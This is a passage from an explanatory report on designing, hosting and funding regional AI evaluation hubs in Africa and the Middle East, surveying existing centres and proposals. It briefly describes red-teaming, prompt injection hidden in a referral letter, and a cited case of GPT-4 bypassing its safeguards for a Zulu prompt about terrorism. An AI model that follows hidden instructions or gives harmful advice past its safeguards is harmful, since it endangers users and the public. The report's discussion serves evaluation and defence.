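# Regional AI evaluation hubs in Africa and the Middle East: how to design, host, fund and share them

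## What a regional AI evaluation hub does

A regional AI evaluation hub is a centre, or a linked set of centres, that tests AI systems for several neighbouring states. A health ministry, a regulator or a supplier brings it a system. The hub's staff work out what the client needs to know, run the tests, and report how the system performed and where it failed. As of late 2026, Africa and the Middle East have national and university testing centres and several proposals for regional ones, but no organisation there appears to test AI for several states under an agreement between them. The case for such a hub therefore rests on those proposals, on what AI institutes do elsewhere, and on regional bodies in other fields.

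### Evaluation, benchmark, red-teaming and certification

People use these four words loosely, and an imaginary product helps to distinguish them. The product is a clinic assistant, a phone program for nurses sold in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. A nurse describes a patient in Swahili, and the program replies in the same language with likely causes, warning signs and advice on whether to send the patient to hospital.

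An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how often it fails and what harm it may cause. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a ten-member international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they run any tests. Similarly, France's evaluation institute recommends that testers short of time and computing power start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

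For the clinic assistant, the decision might be whether nurses may rely on it when they choose which feverish children to refer to hospital. The evaluators can then largely ignore its general medical knowledge and focus on how often it misses emergencies. Unnecessary referrals matter less, but they still count because a small hospital can see only a limited number of children. The evaluators will also need a baseline, and the most useful one is the referrals nurses make without the assistant.

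NAAIMES uses "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean one set of tasks given to a model. It notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider sense suits a hub better because its clients want an answer about a product and seldom care which set of tasks produced it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare systems. For the assistant, a benchmark might contain 500 short case descriptions in Swahili, each with an answer that a panel of paediatricians has agreed on. The hub's staff test the assistant on all 500 cases and count the correct referrals and the missed emergencies. Because the cases and the scoring rule stay the same, they can later test a rival product or an updated version of the assistant and compare the scores.

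Someone has to mark the 500 free-text replies. Evaluators now often use another language model for this, and NAAIMES advises checking a representative sample of its marks against human judgement, which here means that of clinicians who read Swahili. The cases could also leak into a developer's training data, and the system may then score higher than it would on cases it has not seen. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or the answers private, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the hub's work.

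The assistant may make dangerous mistakes in use even if it makes none in testing. If it makes none in 500 cases, the hub can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous mistakes on similar cases is below about 0.6% (roughly three divided by the number of cases). If nurses ask it 200,000 such questions in a year, it could still give up to about 1,200 dangerous answers. The hub would need about 300,000 cases without a failure to lower the limit on the rate to one in 100,000.

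Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out where this boundary falls in general. Above a certain rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can give strong evidence of safety, and a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size can give such evidence, assuming a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. Kaur found eight existing evaluation suites adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A hub could therefore learn a good deal from its 500 cases about common bad advice on fever, but very little about rare fatal errors.

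The benchmark also doesn't measure what nurses do with the replies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which score a system's output against a fixed test set, from trials, which give randomly chosen people access to AI and measure the effect on their work. Such a trial is one way to run a deployment test, which tests the system together with the people, institution and equipment involved in its use.

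In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, without following a fixed script. A midwife might describe a patient in the mixture of Swahili and English that her colleagues speak, leave out the child's age, or ask for an adult dose and mention only afterwards that the patient weighs nine kilograms. A security specialist might hide an instruction inside a referral letter and see whether the assistant follows it. The hub records each failure with the exact input that caused it, so that the supplier can reproduce and fix it. These records can't give a failure rate for everyday use, because the testers choose inputs likely to cause failures rather than a representative sample of the questions nurses ask.

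Attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed more often in languages for which developers have little training data, as Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) point out in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They cite a case in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave advice on terrorism in reply to a prompt in Zulu. Newer models may well do better, but an English-speaking red team could still pass the clinic assistant and miss failures that a Swahili-speaking team would find quickly.

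A long list of successful attacks can also mislead. Kaur extends the calculation to red-teaming and finds that an attack's value as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. An attack that works on almost every product, safe or unsafe, provides little evidence about the one being tested.

Certification is a formal statement, issued after testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, defines testing as finding out one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. The result of a test can therefore be just a number. To certify a system, a reviewer compares the result with a requirement, for example that the assistant must refer at least 95% of children who show a danger sign. The reviewer decides whether the evidence shows that the system meets the requirement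 and, if it does, issues the statement. ISO/IEC adds that the statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

The standard requires the certifier to be a third party, independent of the supplier and without a user's interest in the product. A supplier that vouches for its own assistant is making a declaration. A government purchasing office that tests the assistant is a second party, because it represents the users. A hub that answers to the health ministries that buy the assistant might therefore be able to test it but not, in the strict sense, to certify it. The standard also provides for surveillance, the repeat checks that keep a certificate valid, and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. These provisions matter more for the assistant than for a thermometer, because the supplier can replace the language model behind the assistant without changing anything the nurse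 sees.

Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, so the hub could be accredited but the clinic assistant could not. ISO describes accreditation as useful but optional confirmation, and a certifier without it may still be reputable.

### How a testing centre differs from its neighbours

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Some, including the British one, now call themselves AI security institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations" that help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The network is now called NAAIMES. Kenya, a founding member, is still the only African member, and there are no Middle Eastern members. Each institute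 serves a single government, or in one case the European Union, and concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. A regional hub could do some of that work, but neighbouring countries would probably ask it to test AI assistants for clinics more often than frontier models.

A regulator can refuse a product a licence or order the supplier to withdraw it. A testing centre supplies evidence and has no such legal power. Suppose the hub reports that the assistant misses 3% of emergencies. One country might accept that figure because many of its clinics have no doctor within a day's travel, while a neighbour with better transport might reject it. Both can act on the same report without the hub having to judge which decision is right.

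Research programmes choose their own questions and count a new finding as success. Much of a testing centre's value comes from routine work, such as running last year's test in exactly the same way on this year's version of a model. NAAIMES tells evaluators to log all inputs and outputs, the model version and every setting, so that others can repeat the run. One host can do both research and testing, and proposals often combine them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and develop policy. A host that takes on all three should expect its staff to disagree about which comes first.

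Testing needs computing power, and Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, a shortage that makes complex automated tests of frontier models difficult for African groups. Testing the clinic assistant needs far less, because the program runs on the supplier's machines and asking it 500 questions takes little more than a laptop and an internet connection. The main expense is the paediatricians. A government that has paid for a data centre has therefore covered only part of what testing requires, and for many products not the most expensive part.

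### The regional bodies

A shared hub would need an agreement between states, and probably an existing organisation to carry it. The likely ones are these:

- The African Union (AU) is the continent-wide organisation of African states, and its Continental AI Strategy of 2024 calls for technical standards on the safety and security of AI.
- The regional economic communities are treaty groupings of neighbouring African states, among them ECOWAS in West Africa, the East African Community (EAC) and, in the south, SADC.
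- Smart Africa is an alliance for digital development, with 40 African member countries in May 2025, that initiated an Africa AI Council.
- The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) joins Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### Pooling, for and against

A regional hub lets countries share evaluators who understand both machine testing and local medicine, who are scarce. Segun and colleagues, using an international index with data from late 2021 to late 2023, report evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Countries can also share test sets, which are expensive to write and cost the same whether one ministry uses them or five. Shared languages make this easier, since Swahili is spoken in several East African states and Arabic from Morocco to Oman. Where one supplier sells the same assistant in three countries,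 three separate evaluations would mostly repeat each other. A hub representing all three would presumably also find it easier to get the supplier to cooperate.

Recent recommendations give governments 12 to 24 months, or longer, to build national AI governance. Wiaterek and colleagues also think that a regional task force under the Africa AI Council could act sooner and with fewer resources while national offices develop alongside it. No African hub has yet tested this idea.

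The Gulf Accreditation Center describes itself as the accreditation body for the GCC countries, serving medical laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers, among others. Its example suggests that neighbouring states can share a technical service that affects trade and public safety. But accreditation works from international standards, while *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent evaluation practices in AI "are only beginning to emerge". Members of an AI hub would therefore have to agree on the method as well as the budget.

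The case against a regional hub has less written evidence behind it, but it will be familiar to people who have worked in multi-state bodies. Several ministries take longer than one to agree on which product to test first, and the supplier may update the product before they decide. Even if the hub starts quickly, as Wiaterek and colleagues envisage, it may still make decisions slowly. It would also depend on its host for premises, visas, electricity and goodwill. If the host government quarrels with a neighbour, or has a stake in a company whose product is being tested, the other members have reason to worry about the results.

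National laws can also make a shared hub harder to run. Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries, leaving 18 without one, and the 36 laws may not be consistent. A hub building test cases from real patient records may be able to collect them lawfully in one member state but not in another. Requirements for medical software may differ too, so a certificate from one country may not be valid in another unless the two have a mutual recognition agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates. The hub could avoid part of this problem by reporting the same measurements to every member and letting each apply its own requirements, but it would still have to determine which patient data may cross each country's borders.

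## Testing centres and proposals as of late 2026

Three centres that opened between November 2025 and October 2026 do some of the work of a regional evaluation hub, or plan to. The centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) already tests AI products, according to its operators. The one in Cape Town does research and teaching, and the one in Eswatini has proposed a testing laboratory. Each answers to institutions in its own country, not to a group of governments.

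### The UAE's National AI Test and Validation Lab

The UAE's Cyber Security Council, the national authority for cybersecurity policy, announced the lab on 4 May 2026. Its partners, according to WAM (2026), the state news agency, are the American network company Cisco, the Emirati software company Open Innovation AI and a third firm, Emircom. The lab operates in the UAE under the Cyber Security Council's governance, and it assesses six areas:

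- model security, meaning how robust and safe the model itself is
- threat defence, which covers prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the system reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- data integrity, meaning leaks of data and risks to privacy
- supply-chain security, or whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights, the numbers it learned in training
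- agent autonomy, the risks that arise when an AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks
- compliance with the UAE's rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

The lab also aims to check systems against international frameworks, including ISO 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI), NIST's risk management framework, and two catalogues of known attacks and weaknesses, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. A system that passes receives a national certification mark.

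For the Swahili clinic assistant, the lab's threat tests would cover hidden instructions in referral letters, and its data tests would cover leaks of patient records. The health ministry mainly wanted to know how often the assistant fails to refer a child in danger. The lab might count that as "safety" under its first heading, but most of the list concerns security and privacy. The partners announced no tests of medical accuracy or of performance in particular languages. A supplier could therefore earn the mark for an assistant that misses emergencies.

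In the partners' announcement, the lab aims to reach tens of thousands of agents a year within months, while Abed Benaichouche, the chief executive of Open Innovation AI, expects "tens to hundreds of thousands". Over 250 working days, 20,000 agents a year is 80 a day and 200,000 is 800 a day. At either rate, a panel of paediatricians could not mark 500 replies for each product, so software must do nearly all the testing. The full press release, carried by the business site Zawya, describes automated red-teaming and automated policy compliance checks. Automation works well for questions that are the same for every product, such as whether a known jailbreak succeeds, but less well for finding out whether one product suits the nurses in one district.

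Both figures are expectations. The partners describe the lab as operational, but their announcement didn't include how many systems it had tested, passed or failed, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the mark is to earn.

Independence is a further concern for anyone who might copy this design. The partners promised "independent assessment" in their press release, but the lab runs on two commercial products, Cisco's AI Defense and Open Innovation AI's OI AI Security. Open Innovation AI also sells a platform for running AI systems. If a bank ran its chatbot on that platform and then submitted it for certification, the lab would be checking a partner's customer with the partner's own tool. The Cyber Security Council may have rules that separate these roles, but the partners didn't announce any or mention accreditation.

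The lab serves federal and local government, operators of critical infrastructure, and firms in finance, health care, energy and telecommunications. It also accepts developers based in the UAE who want to show that a product meets national requirements before they sell it. These categories exclude the Omani health ministry and a Kenyan supplier. A neighbouring state could still trust the mark, but it would have no say in what the lab tests.

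On 6 October 2026 the Cyber Security Council announced another centre, for cyber resilience and trusted technologies, which it plans to develop with the technology company SCC Middle East "to serve the region and the world". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطور مركزاً للتميز في المرونة السيبرانية والتقنيات الموثوقة لخدمة المنطقة والعالم* (2026), a version of the state agency's report, describes three phases. The centre will first train people in AI, cloud computing, data and cybersecurity, with practical laboratories. It will then run an incubator for start-ups and test technology made in the UAE under realistic operating conditions. Finally, it will help selected Emirati products find customers abroad. The plan treats AI mostly as a subject to teach and other countries chiefly as markets, and the partners didn't offer to test systems for other governments.

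### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched their hub in November 2025. Canadian and British public bodies fund it through the research programme AI4D, whose *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes it as a multidisciplinary laboratory based at the university. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who lead the hub together, also co-wrote the white paper by Segun and colleagues. The hub divides its subject into AI safety, the technical work of making systems reliable, and AI security, the work of defending them against deliberate attack.

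Much of its current work is closer to social research than to either of these. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the main stream under way concerns harms to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to classify and register the harms that women report. They also look for gaps in the policies meant to deal with those harms. The researchers don't score AI systems, but the register could help test designers in London or San Francisco, who otherwise have to guess how people in Cape Town or Lusaka abuse an image generator.

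The hub has not yet started testing. The UCT AI Initiative, the university group that leads it, plans red-teaming workshops, quarterly hackathons, fellowships, honours courses in AI safety and a curriculum on AI diplomacy for African policymakers. It also lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Honours is a one-year degree in South Africa, so most of these students would leave soon after learning the methods. This is a reasonable way to train evaluators for the whole continent, but a testing laboratory would need staff who stay longer.

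The hub is meant for all of Africa. Researchers can apply for collaboration and computing resources, policymakers can ask for toolkits and technical help, and communities can report harms. It doesn't advertise a service for testing products that ministries or suppliers submit. A ministry could still ask for help deciding what to require of the clinic assistant before buying it, which may be more useful at that stage than a score.

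### The Eswatini centre

The Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA) and AICE Africa, an organisation that works on AI governance and skills, launched the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. The news site allAfrica reported that ESWASA provides leadership, standards expertise and coordination within the country. AICE Africa does the technical work and training and contributes its knowledge of AI governance.

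The centre will begin with ESWASA's own operations. The partners are developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that will hold information on standards, manage certification and inspection work, and answer questions in conversation. Professional training, services for industry and regional cooperation will come later. EswasaOne would be a good first system for the centre to test, because a wrong answer about which standard applies could cause a small manufacturer to fail an inspection. ESWASA's staff already know the right answers, so they could write and mark a benchmark without hiring anyone.

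The laboratory remains a proposal. It would assess systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reports that it would also develop shared assessment methods, benchmarking resources and an African AI Standards Baseline Report for regulators, businesses and standards bodies. Neighbouring countries could use published methods immediately, without joining an organisation or paying a subscription. The baseline report could be useful even if the laboratory never opens.

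The partners intend to draw on two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001, which the UAE lab also uses, and ISO/IEC 23894. The first sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and the second gives guidance on managing risk. Neither specifies how many Swahili or siSwati case descriptions a clinic assistant should be tested on, or how many errors are acceptable, so a supplier could follow both and still have a poor product. The laboratory would have to write or borrow tests that set those numbers. The partners accept that any certification service will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

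The centre also plans to help businesses and public institutions adopt AI, which could bring in income and teach its staff how firms use these systems. But, as in auditing, a centre that advised a company on introducing a system can't convincingly certify it afterwards. Using separate teams for advice and assessment might be enough to solve this, or ESWASA could do the assessments and leave the advice to AICE Africa.

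Ncamiso Mhlanga, ESWASA's executive director, has said the authority will start with itself and then extend its expertise to businesses and institutions across the continent. The partners will hold a summit in Mbabane in July 2027 to promote cooperation, but at the launch they named no other government as a participant. ESWASA is a national body. If it had the necessary laboratory, it could sell a test to a company in Mozambique, but Mozambique's regulator would have no duty to accept the result.

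### Other countries

Rwanda also wants to be a regional hub, but for using AI. iAfrica's *Rwanda, Kenya Press for Inclusive, Applied AI at Global Digital Cooperation Forum* reports that Yves Iradukunda, Rwanda's minister of state for digital technology, spoke to members of the Digital Cooperation Organization about infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in health care, farming, education and finance. At the same forum, the Kenyan minister William Kabogo argued that no country can manage the risks of AI alone, and said his government was finalising policy frameworks on adoption and responsible use. The article mentions no plans for a testing body in either country. Kenya does have the advantage of belonging to NAAIMES, where it can compare methods with other governments' evaluators.

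Policy is further advanced than testing in several other countries. Segun and colleagues note that Morocco's National Human Rights Council has called for AI design that protects human rights from the start and appointed a scientific committee to carry this out. They also cite South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework, which calls for ways to identify and reduce AI risks. Rwanda's national policy suggests guidelines for public purchasing, and an office that had to follow them would be a natural client for a hub.

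Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Nigeria, Israel and Türkiye may have testing units inside a ministry, standards body or university. A government that wants to start a hub should ask its neighbours before assuming that no one in the region has experience.

### Proposals for new institutes

Segun and colleagues set out the most ambitious of the African proposals in a five-part plan:

1. a policy approach based on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to harm
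2. an African AI Safety Institute
3. public education about AI, from schools to government offices
4. a system of early warning against AI-driven threats, with benchmarks for more than 25 African languages
5. an annual forum on AI safety and security, run by the African Union (AU).

Besides testing African models, the proposed institute would seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. It would also form local teams to work on specific problems such as misinformation, and help governments and regulators build their skills. The emphasis on local models leaves a gap, because a company in Nairobi may write a clinic assistant but run it on an American or Chinese model, and Segun and colleagues describe the continent as dependent on foreign AI. The institute would need to test finished products as well as models, wherever their components come from.

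The plan's language benchmarks are part of its warning system, which would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. They would measure how well the system's detectors work in languages such as Oromo. A benchmark of medical advice in Oromo would be separate, although the two could share translators and reviewers.

The annual forum gives states their clearest role in the proposal. It would include all 55 AU members, have a first mandate of at least ten years, draft model regulations and publish a yearly report on AI safety. It would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members, which could help a hub get access to the companies' systems. Segun and colleagues don't say which body would own the institute, where it would be based or how states would join it.

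Their best-known figure, 26.8%, refers to the 11 of 41 African countries already mentioned. To be counted, a country needed only one of three kinds of evidence: a government framework, a government action or the work of a group outside government. Only Kenya had all three. The data stop in November 2023, before the AU's strategy, South Africa's draft framework and the centres in Cape Town and Mbabane, so the figure is a fair measure of how late the continent started but a poor guide to 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance scheduled a second edition of the index for July 2026, and anyone who cites 26.8% should check it against the new count.

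Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution in May 2025, proposed that the Africa AI Council start by bringing existing African experts together in a temporary working group on safety and security. The group would draw up a common African position, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. It would also plan a permanent regional task force, whose experts would check that AI systems in use meet safety standards and study how risks appear in particular countries.

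The task force is meant to hold this role temporarily. As governments build their own units, those units would carry out local evaluations and the task force would become a forum for exchanging methods. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing groups, including the ILINA Program and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. They leave the Council to decide on the host, the degree of autonomy and staff recruitment.

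They also acknowledge a weakness in their plan, because they expect the Council to focus on promoting innovation and avoid heavily regulatory positions. A safety group inside such a body might find its warnings unwelcome, so they ask the Council to host the group but leave it enough independence to work with others. Whether this would be enough depends on who appoints the members and who can block a report's publication.

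The two African proposals are less independent of each other than they look. Wiaterek and her co-author Cecil Abungu also co-wrote the white paper with Adams, who was a lead drafter of the AU's strategy. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't make the proposals wrong. But their agreement shows that one well-connected circle of researchers wants a regional body, and is little evidence of whether finance ministries do.

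The third proposal, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), is a policy brief from the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai. It argues for a national AI safety institute in the UAE to research the security of advanced AI, verification methods and international coordination. The brief bases its case on the country's record in cybersecurity, good relations with competing AI powers and large state investment in AI. It also refers to a 2025 agreement with the United States that requires the UAE to keep American technology from passing to others, an obligation an institute would help it meet.

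The brief's ambitions are global and include a role for the UAE in developing cross-border standards. According to the brief, data centres in Abu Dhabi could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles. Those people would be customers for Emirati computing, but their governments wouldn't necessarily help to decide how the institute tests what runs on it. The lab that the Cyber Security Council opened ten months later covers product checks but leaves most of the research agenda undone.

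### What the Africa AI Council has done

The Brookings proposal depends on the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa announced the Council in Rabat in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at a summit in Kigali, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council Launches to Drive Continent's AI Innovation* (2025). The summit endorsed the Council in April, but Smart Africa was still inviting nominations until 12 September, iAfrica (2025) reported. Smart Africa's board formally established the Council in November.

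allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release from a paying partner of the news site, sets out how the Council fits together. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, chairs the board above it, which includes 42 African heads of state, an AU commissioner and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The Council itself has seven ministers and eight independent members, among them employees of Google and Microsoft. Its mandate is to make recommendations that will help Africa to use AI widely, responsibly and to its own benefit.

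The Council's recommendations go to a board on which most African heads of state sit, which is a strength of this arrangement. But if the Council oversaw testing, Google and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest as members, because a task force would sooner or later have to test the AI models and services they sell. The Council would need a rule that keeps such members out of decisions about what the task force tests and publishes. A recommendation to set up a task force, like the Council's advice in general, would bind no one until governments acted on it.

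The Council held its first in-person meeting in March 2026, alongside a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships to speed up AI adoption, but no decision on safety or testing. One of the themes for which Smart Africa had sought nominations covers regulation, standards, policy and ethics, and a safety working group would fit there.

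The Council has also outlined a strategy that includes a proposed investment fund. THD, a Tunisian technology site whose chief executive sits on the Council, describes an emphasis on start-ups, data centres and training in *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé*. The strategy favours planning through the regional economic communities over purely national plans, which would at least suit a shared hub. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). So far Smart Africa has put more visible effort into adopting AI than into evaluating it.

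### Cooperation without shared testing

Some groups already connect several countries. The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network brings together officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia, with the Global Center on AI Governance as its secretariat. Its members met behind closed doors at India's AI summit in 2026 to discuss infrastructure, regulation and safety. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began in February 2026, links fifteen organisations, mostly from Africa, India and Latin America, and plans community-led assessments. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* describes the Africa Public Interest AI Council, which has no connection with Smart Africa's similarly named Council. Its six independent members will commission research and advise governments, but won't regulate or run AI projects.

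Neither these bodies nor the centres in the UAE, Cape Town and Eswatini test AI systems for several states under an agreement between those states. The policymaker network comes closest politically, because officials from five African governments already meet in it, and the UAE lab comes closest technically, though it works for one country.

| Body | Owner and host | Partners | What it tests now | What it only plans | Whom it serves |
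|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Test and Validation Lab | UAE Cyber Security Council, in the UAE | Cisco, Open Innovation AI, Emircom | AI models, agents and applications in six areas, according to its operators | Tens of thousands of agents a year | UAE government bodies, major industries and UAE-based developers |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | UCT AI Initiative, at the University of Cape Town | Global Center on AI Governance | No testing service; research on harms to women and girls | Red-teaming workshops, hackathons and courses | Researchers, governments and communities across Africa |
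| AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence | Eswatini Standards Authority, in Eswatini | AICE Africa | No laboratory yet | Laboratory, shared methods, baseline report and possibly certification | The authority itself, then businesses and public bodies, later other African institutions |
| Centre for cyber resilience and trusted technologies | UAE Cyber Security Council, in the UAE | SCC Middle East | Not yet open | AI training and tests of technology made in the UAE | UAE organisations and start-ups; buyers abroad |
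| African AI Safety Institute, a proposal by Segun and colleagues | Undecided | African researchers and policy experts | Not yet founded | Tests of African models, research and policy work | African governments and the public |
| Regional task force, a proposal by Wiaterek and colleagues | Africa AI Council to initiate; host undecided | Existing African research groups | Not yet founded | Checks on AI systems in use and research on regional risks | African governments |
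| UAE AI Safety Institute, a proposal by MBRSG | A national body in the UAE | International partners, including the United States | Not yet founded | Security research, verification and work on international standards | The UAE first, with global ambitions |

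## Choosing the structure: one centre, national branches or a network

Governments that want to share a hub have to decide how many sites it will have and how it will handle requests. They also have to choose its legal form, which determines who employs its staff and whose courts can demand its files. The two choices are mostly independent, since a treaty body can run one office or ten, and a university can lead a network.

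Suppose Uganda's health ministry wants to buy the clinic assistant, and the supplier has just added Luganda. The ministry needs to know how well the assistant spots emergencies in both Luganda and Swahili.

### One request, four structures

A single centre, say in Nairobi, does all the work with one team. The ministry's national focal point, the office that handles Uganda's dealings with the hub, sends the request. The director checks that it falls within the hub's mandate and puts it in the queue. The staff agree with the ministry on what to measure, get access from the supplier, assemble the cases, run the tests and hire clinicians to mark the replies. They send a draft to the supplier, who can correct factual errors, and then send the final report to the ministry.

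Few people have to agree on each decision, so decisions are quick, but the queue may be long. If eight states each send three requests a year and the team needs two months per test, it will finish six tests in the first year and have 18 left over. The Luganda cases will also be hard to do well from Nairobi, because the staff would have to hire Ugandan clinicians remotely and few of the staff could check the marking themselves.

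In a centre with national branches, the hub keeps a small office in Kampala, with perhaps three people, and the ministry takes its request there. The branch staff work out with the ministry what to measure, recruit Ugandan clinicians and collect Luganda cases. The central office supplies the written method and the testing software, deals with the supplier and runs the cases. It asks a second panel to re-mark a sample of the replies, and then issues the report. This structure improves the language work but adds a handover and enlarges the payroll. Three people in each of eight states makes 24 staff, not counting the central office.

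A network of equal centres has no head office. The ministry writes to the Ugandan member, which might be an existing university group or standards body. That member passes the request to the centre coordinating the network that year, which divides the work. The Kenyan centre might attack the assistant with hidden instructions while the Tanzanian centre runs the Swahili cases and the Ugandan centre runs the Luganda ones. The coordinator combines the results, and the Ugandan centre takes the report to the ministry.

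The centres can work at the same time, but the report can't be finished until the slowest centre is done. Their results are comparable only if they test in the same way, so the members need to agree on a protocol before the first request arrives. Rotating the coordinator role prevents one country from running the network permanently, but each coordinator hands over at about the time it has learned the job. A small permanent secretariat would solve this, though it might gradually turn into a head office.

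Uganda could also ask a national laboratory in a neighbouring country to run the test. The ministry would sign a contract specifying the test, the deadline, any fee and who may see the results. The laboratory would run the test when its own government's work allowed, and report to the ministry as it would to any other client. Testing could start within months because nobody would have to found a new institution. The ministry could send its own Luganda-speaking clinicians, but it would have no vote on the laboratory's methods or priorities. The UAE's lab could do this if it accepted requests from foreign ministries.

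Since the region has no such hub yet, the comparison below is a reasoned estimate.

| Structure | Speed | Cost | Languages | If one site closes | Who can block a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single centre | Quick decisions, but one queue for everyone | One set of staff and premises | Strong in the host's languages, weaker in others | All testing stops | The director or board, and in practice the host government |
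| Centre with national branches | One extra handover | Highest shared budget | At least the main languages of each member | Losing a branch affects one country; losing the centre affects all | The centre, or a branch that delays a request |
| Network with a rotating coordinator | Parallel work, held up by the slowest member | Small shared budget, but each state pays for its own centre | Widest, if every member can really test | The others continue | Each centre for its own share; any member, if publication needs consensus |
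| National laboratory serving neighbours | Quickest to start; neighbours wait behind the host's own work | Lowest, mainly fees | The host's, plus any that clients supply | Neighbours lose the service | The host government |

Public health budgets give a rough idea of what a central body and national centres might cost. Planners of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, expected to spend $5.1 million on setting it up and running it for 18 months, according to the African Union's *Report of the Commission on the Establishment of the African Centre* (2015). Staff accounted for 55% of that and equipment for 8%. Strengthening existing national centres costs much less per site. Nine national public health institutes shared $1.6 million as centres of excellence, or about $178,000 each, according to African Business' *$1.6million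 Allocated to Nine National Public Health Institutes Centers of Excellence* (2025). But governments had already founded those institutes, and a network of AI centres would also need money to found its centres.

The founders can reduce the risk of a blocked test under any of these structures by writing the rules carefully. The board could set priorities once a year and leave individual requests to the director, who would have to explain any refusal in writing. If a branch or member hasn't refused a request but hasn't started the work within a set time, such as 30 days, the ministry could take the request directly to the central office or the coordinator.

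The founders can change the structure later. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the role of their regional task force to shift as national units mature.

### Counting the agreements

The structure also affects how many agreements governments have to negotiate. If eight states each make a separate agreement with every other, they need 28 in total, or seven per state. If each state deals only with a hub, they need eight, plus a host agreement with the country where the hub is based.

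Linking *n* states bilaterally takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, while a hub takes *n*, so the gap widens as more states join. A ninth state adds eight agreements to the bilateral arrangement and one to the hub. With 14 states, the totals are 91 and 14.

Eight governments can often avoid signing all 28 bilateral agreements without setting up a hub. If seven states buy tests from the eighth, they need only seven contracts. The members of a network can all sign one text, although a single government that objects to a clause can then hold up the other seven. Some agreements are also harder to reach than others. Two ministries might agree in a few weeks to exchange test cases but argue for years over whether to accept each other's certificates.

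A hub needs fewer agreements, but they all depend on it. If one of eight states abandons its bilateral agreements, seven end and 21 still work. If the hub collapses, all eight agreements with it become useless at once. An agreement with a hub should therefore include a way for members to get their test cases and results back.

### Legal forms

A hub will hold confidential data from suppliers, who will give it access to unreleased products and learn from it where those products are weak. It may also hold patient records from ministries. A hub can hold both kinds of data under any of the five legal forms below, but the forms protect the data in different ways, and the details depend on the host country's law.

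States create a treaty body by signing and ratifying a treaty that gives it its own legal personality. It can recruit from any member state under its own staff rules. Such treaties usually protect the organisation's files from search by the host country's police, which should reassure suppliers. The same protection could leave a patient whose record leaks with no court to go to, so the treaty should provide an independent complaints procedure. A treaty can also oblige governments to accept the hub's test results, but it binds only those that ratify it, and ratification can take years, as it did for the African Medicines Agency.

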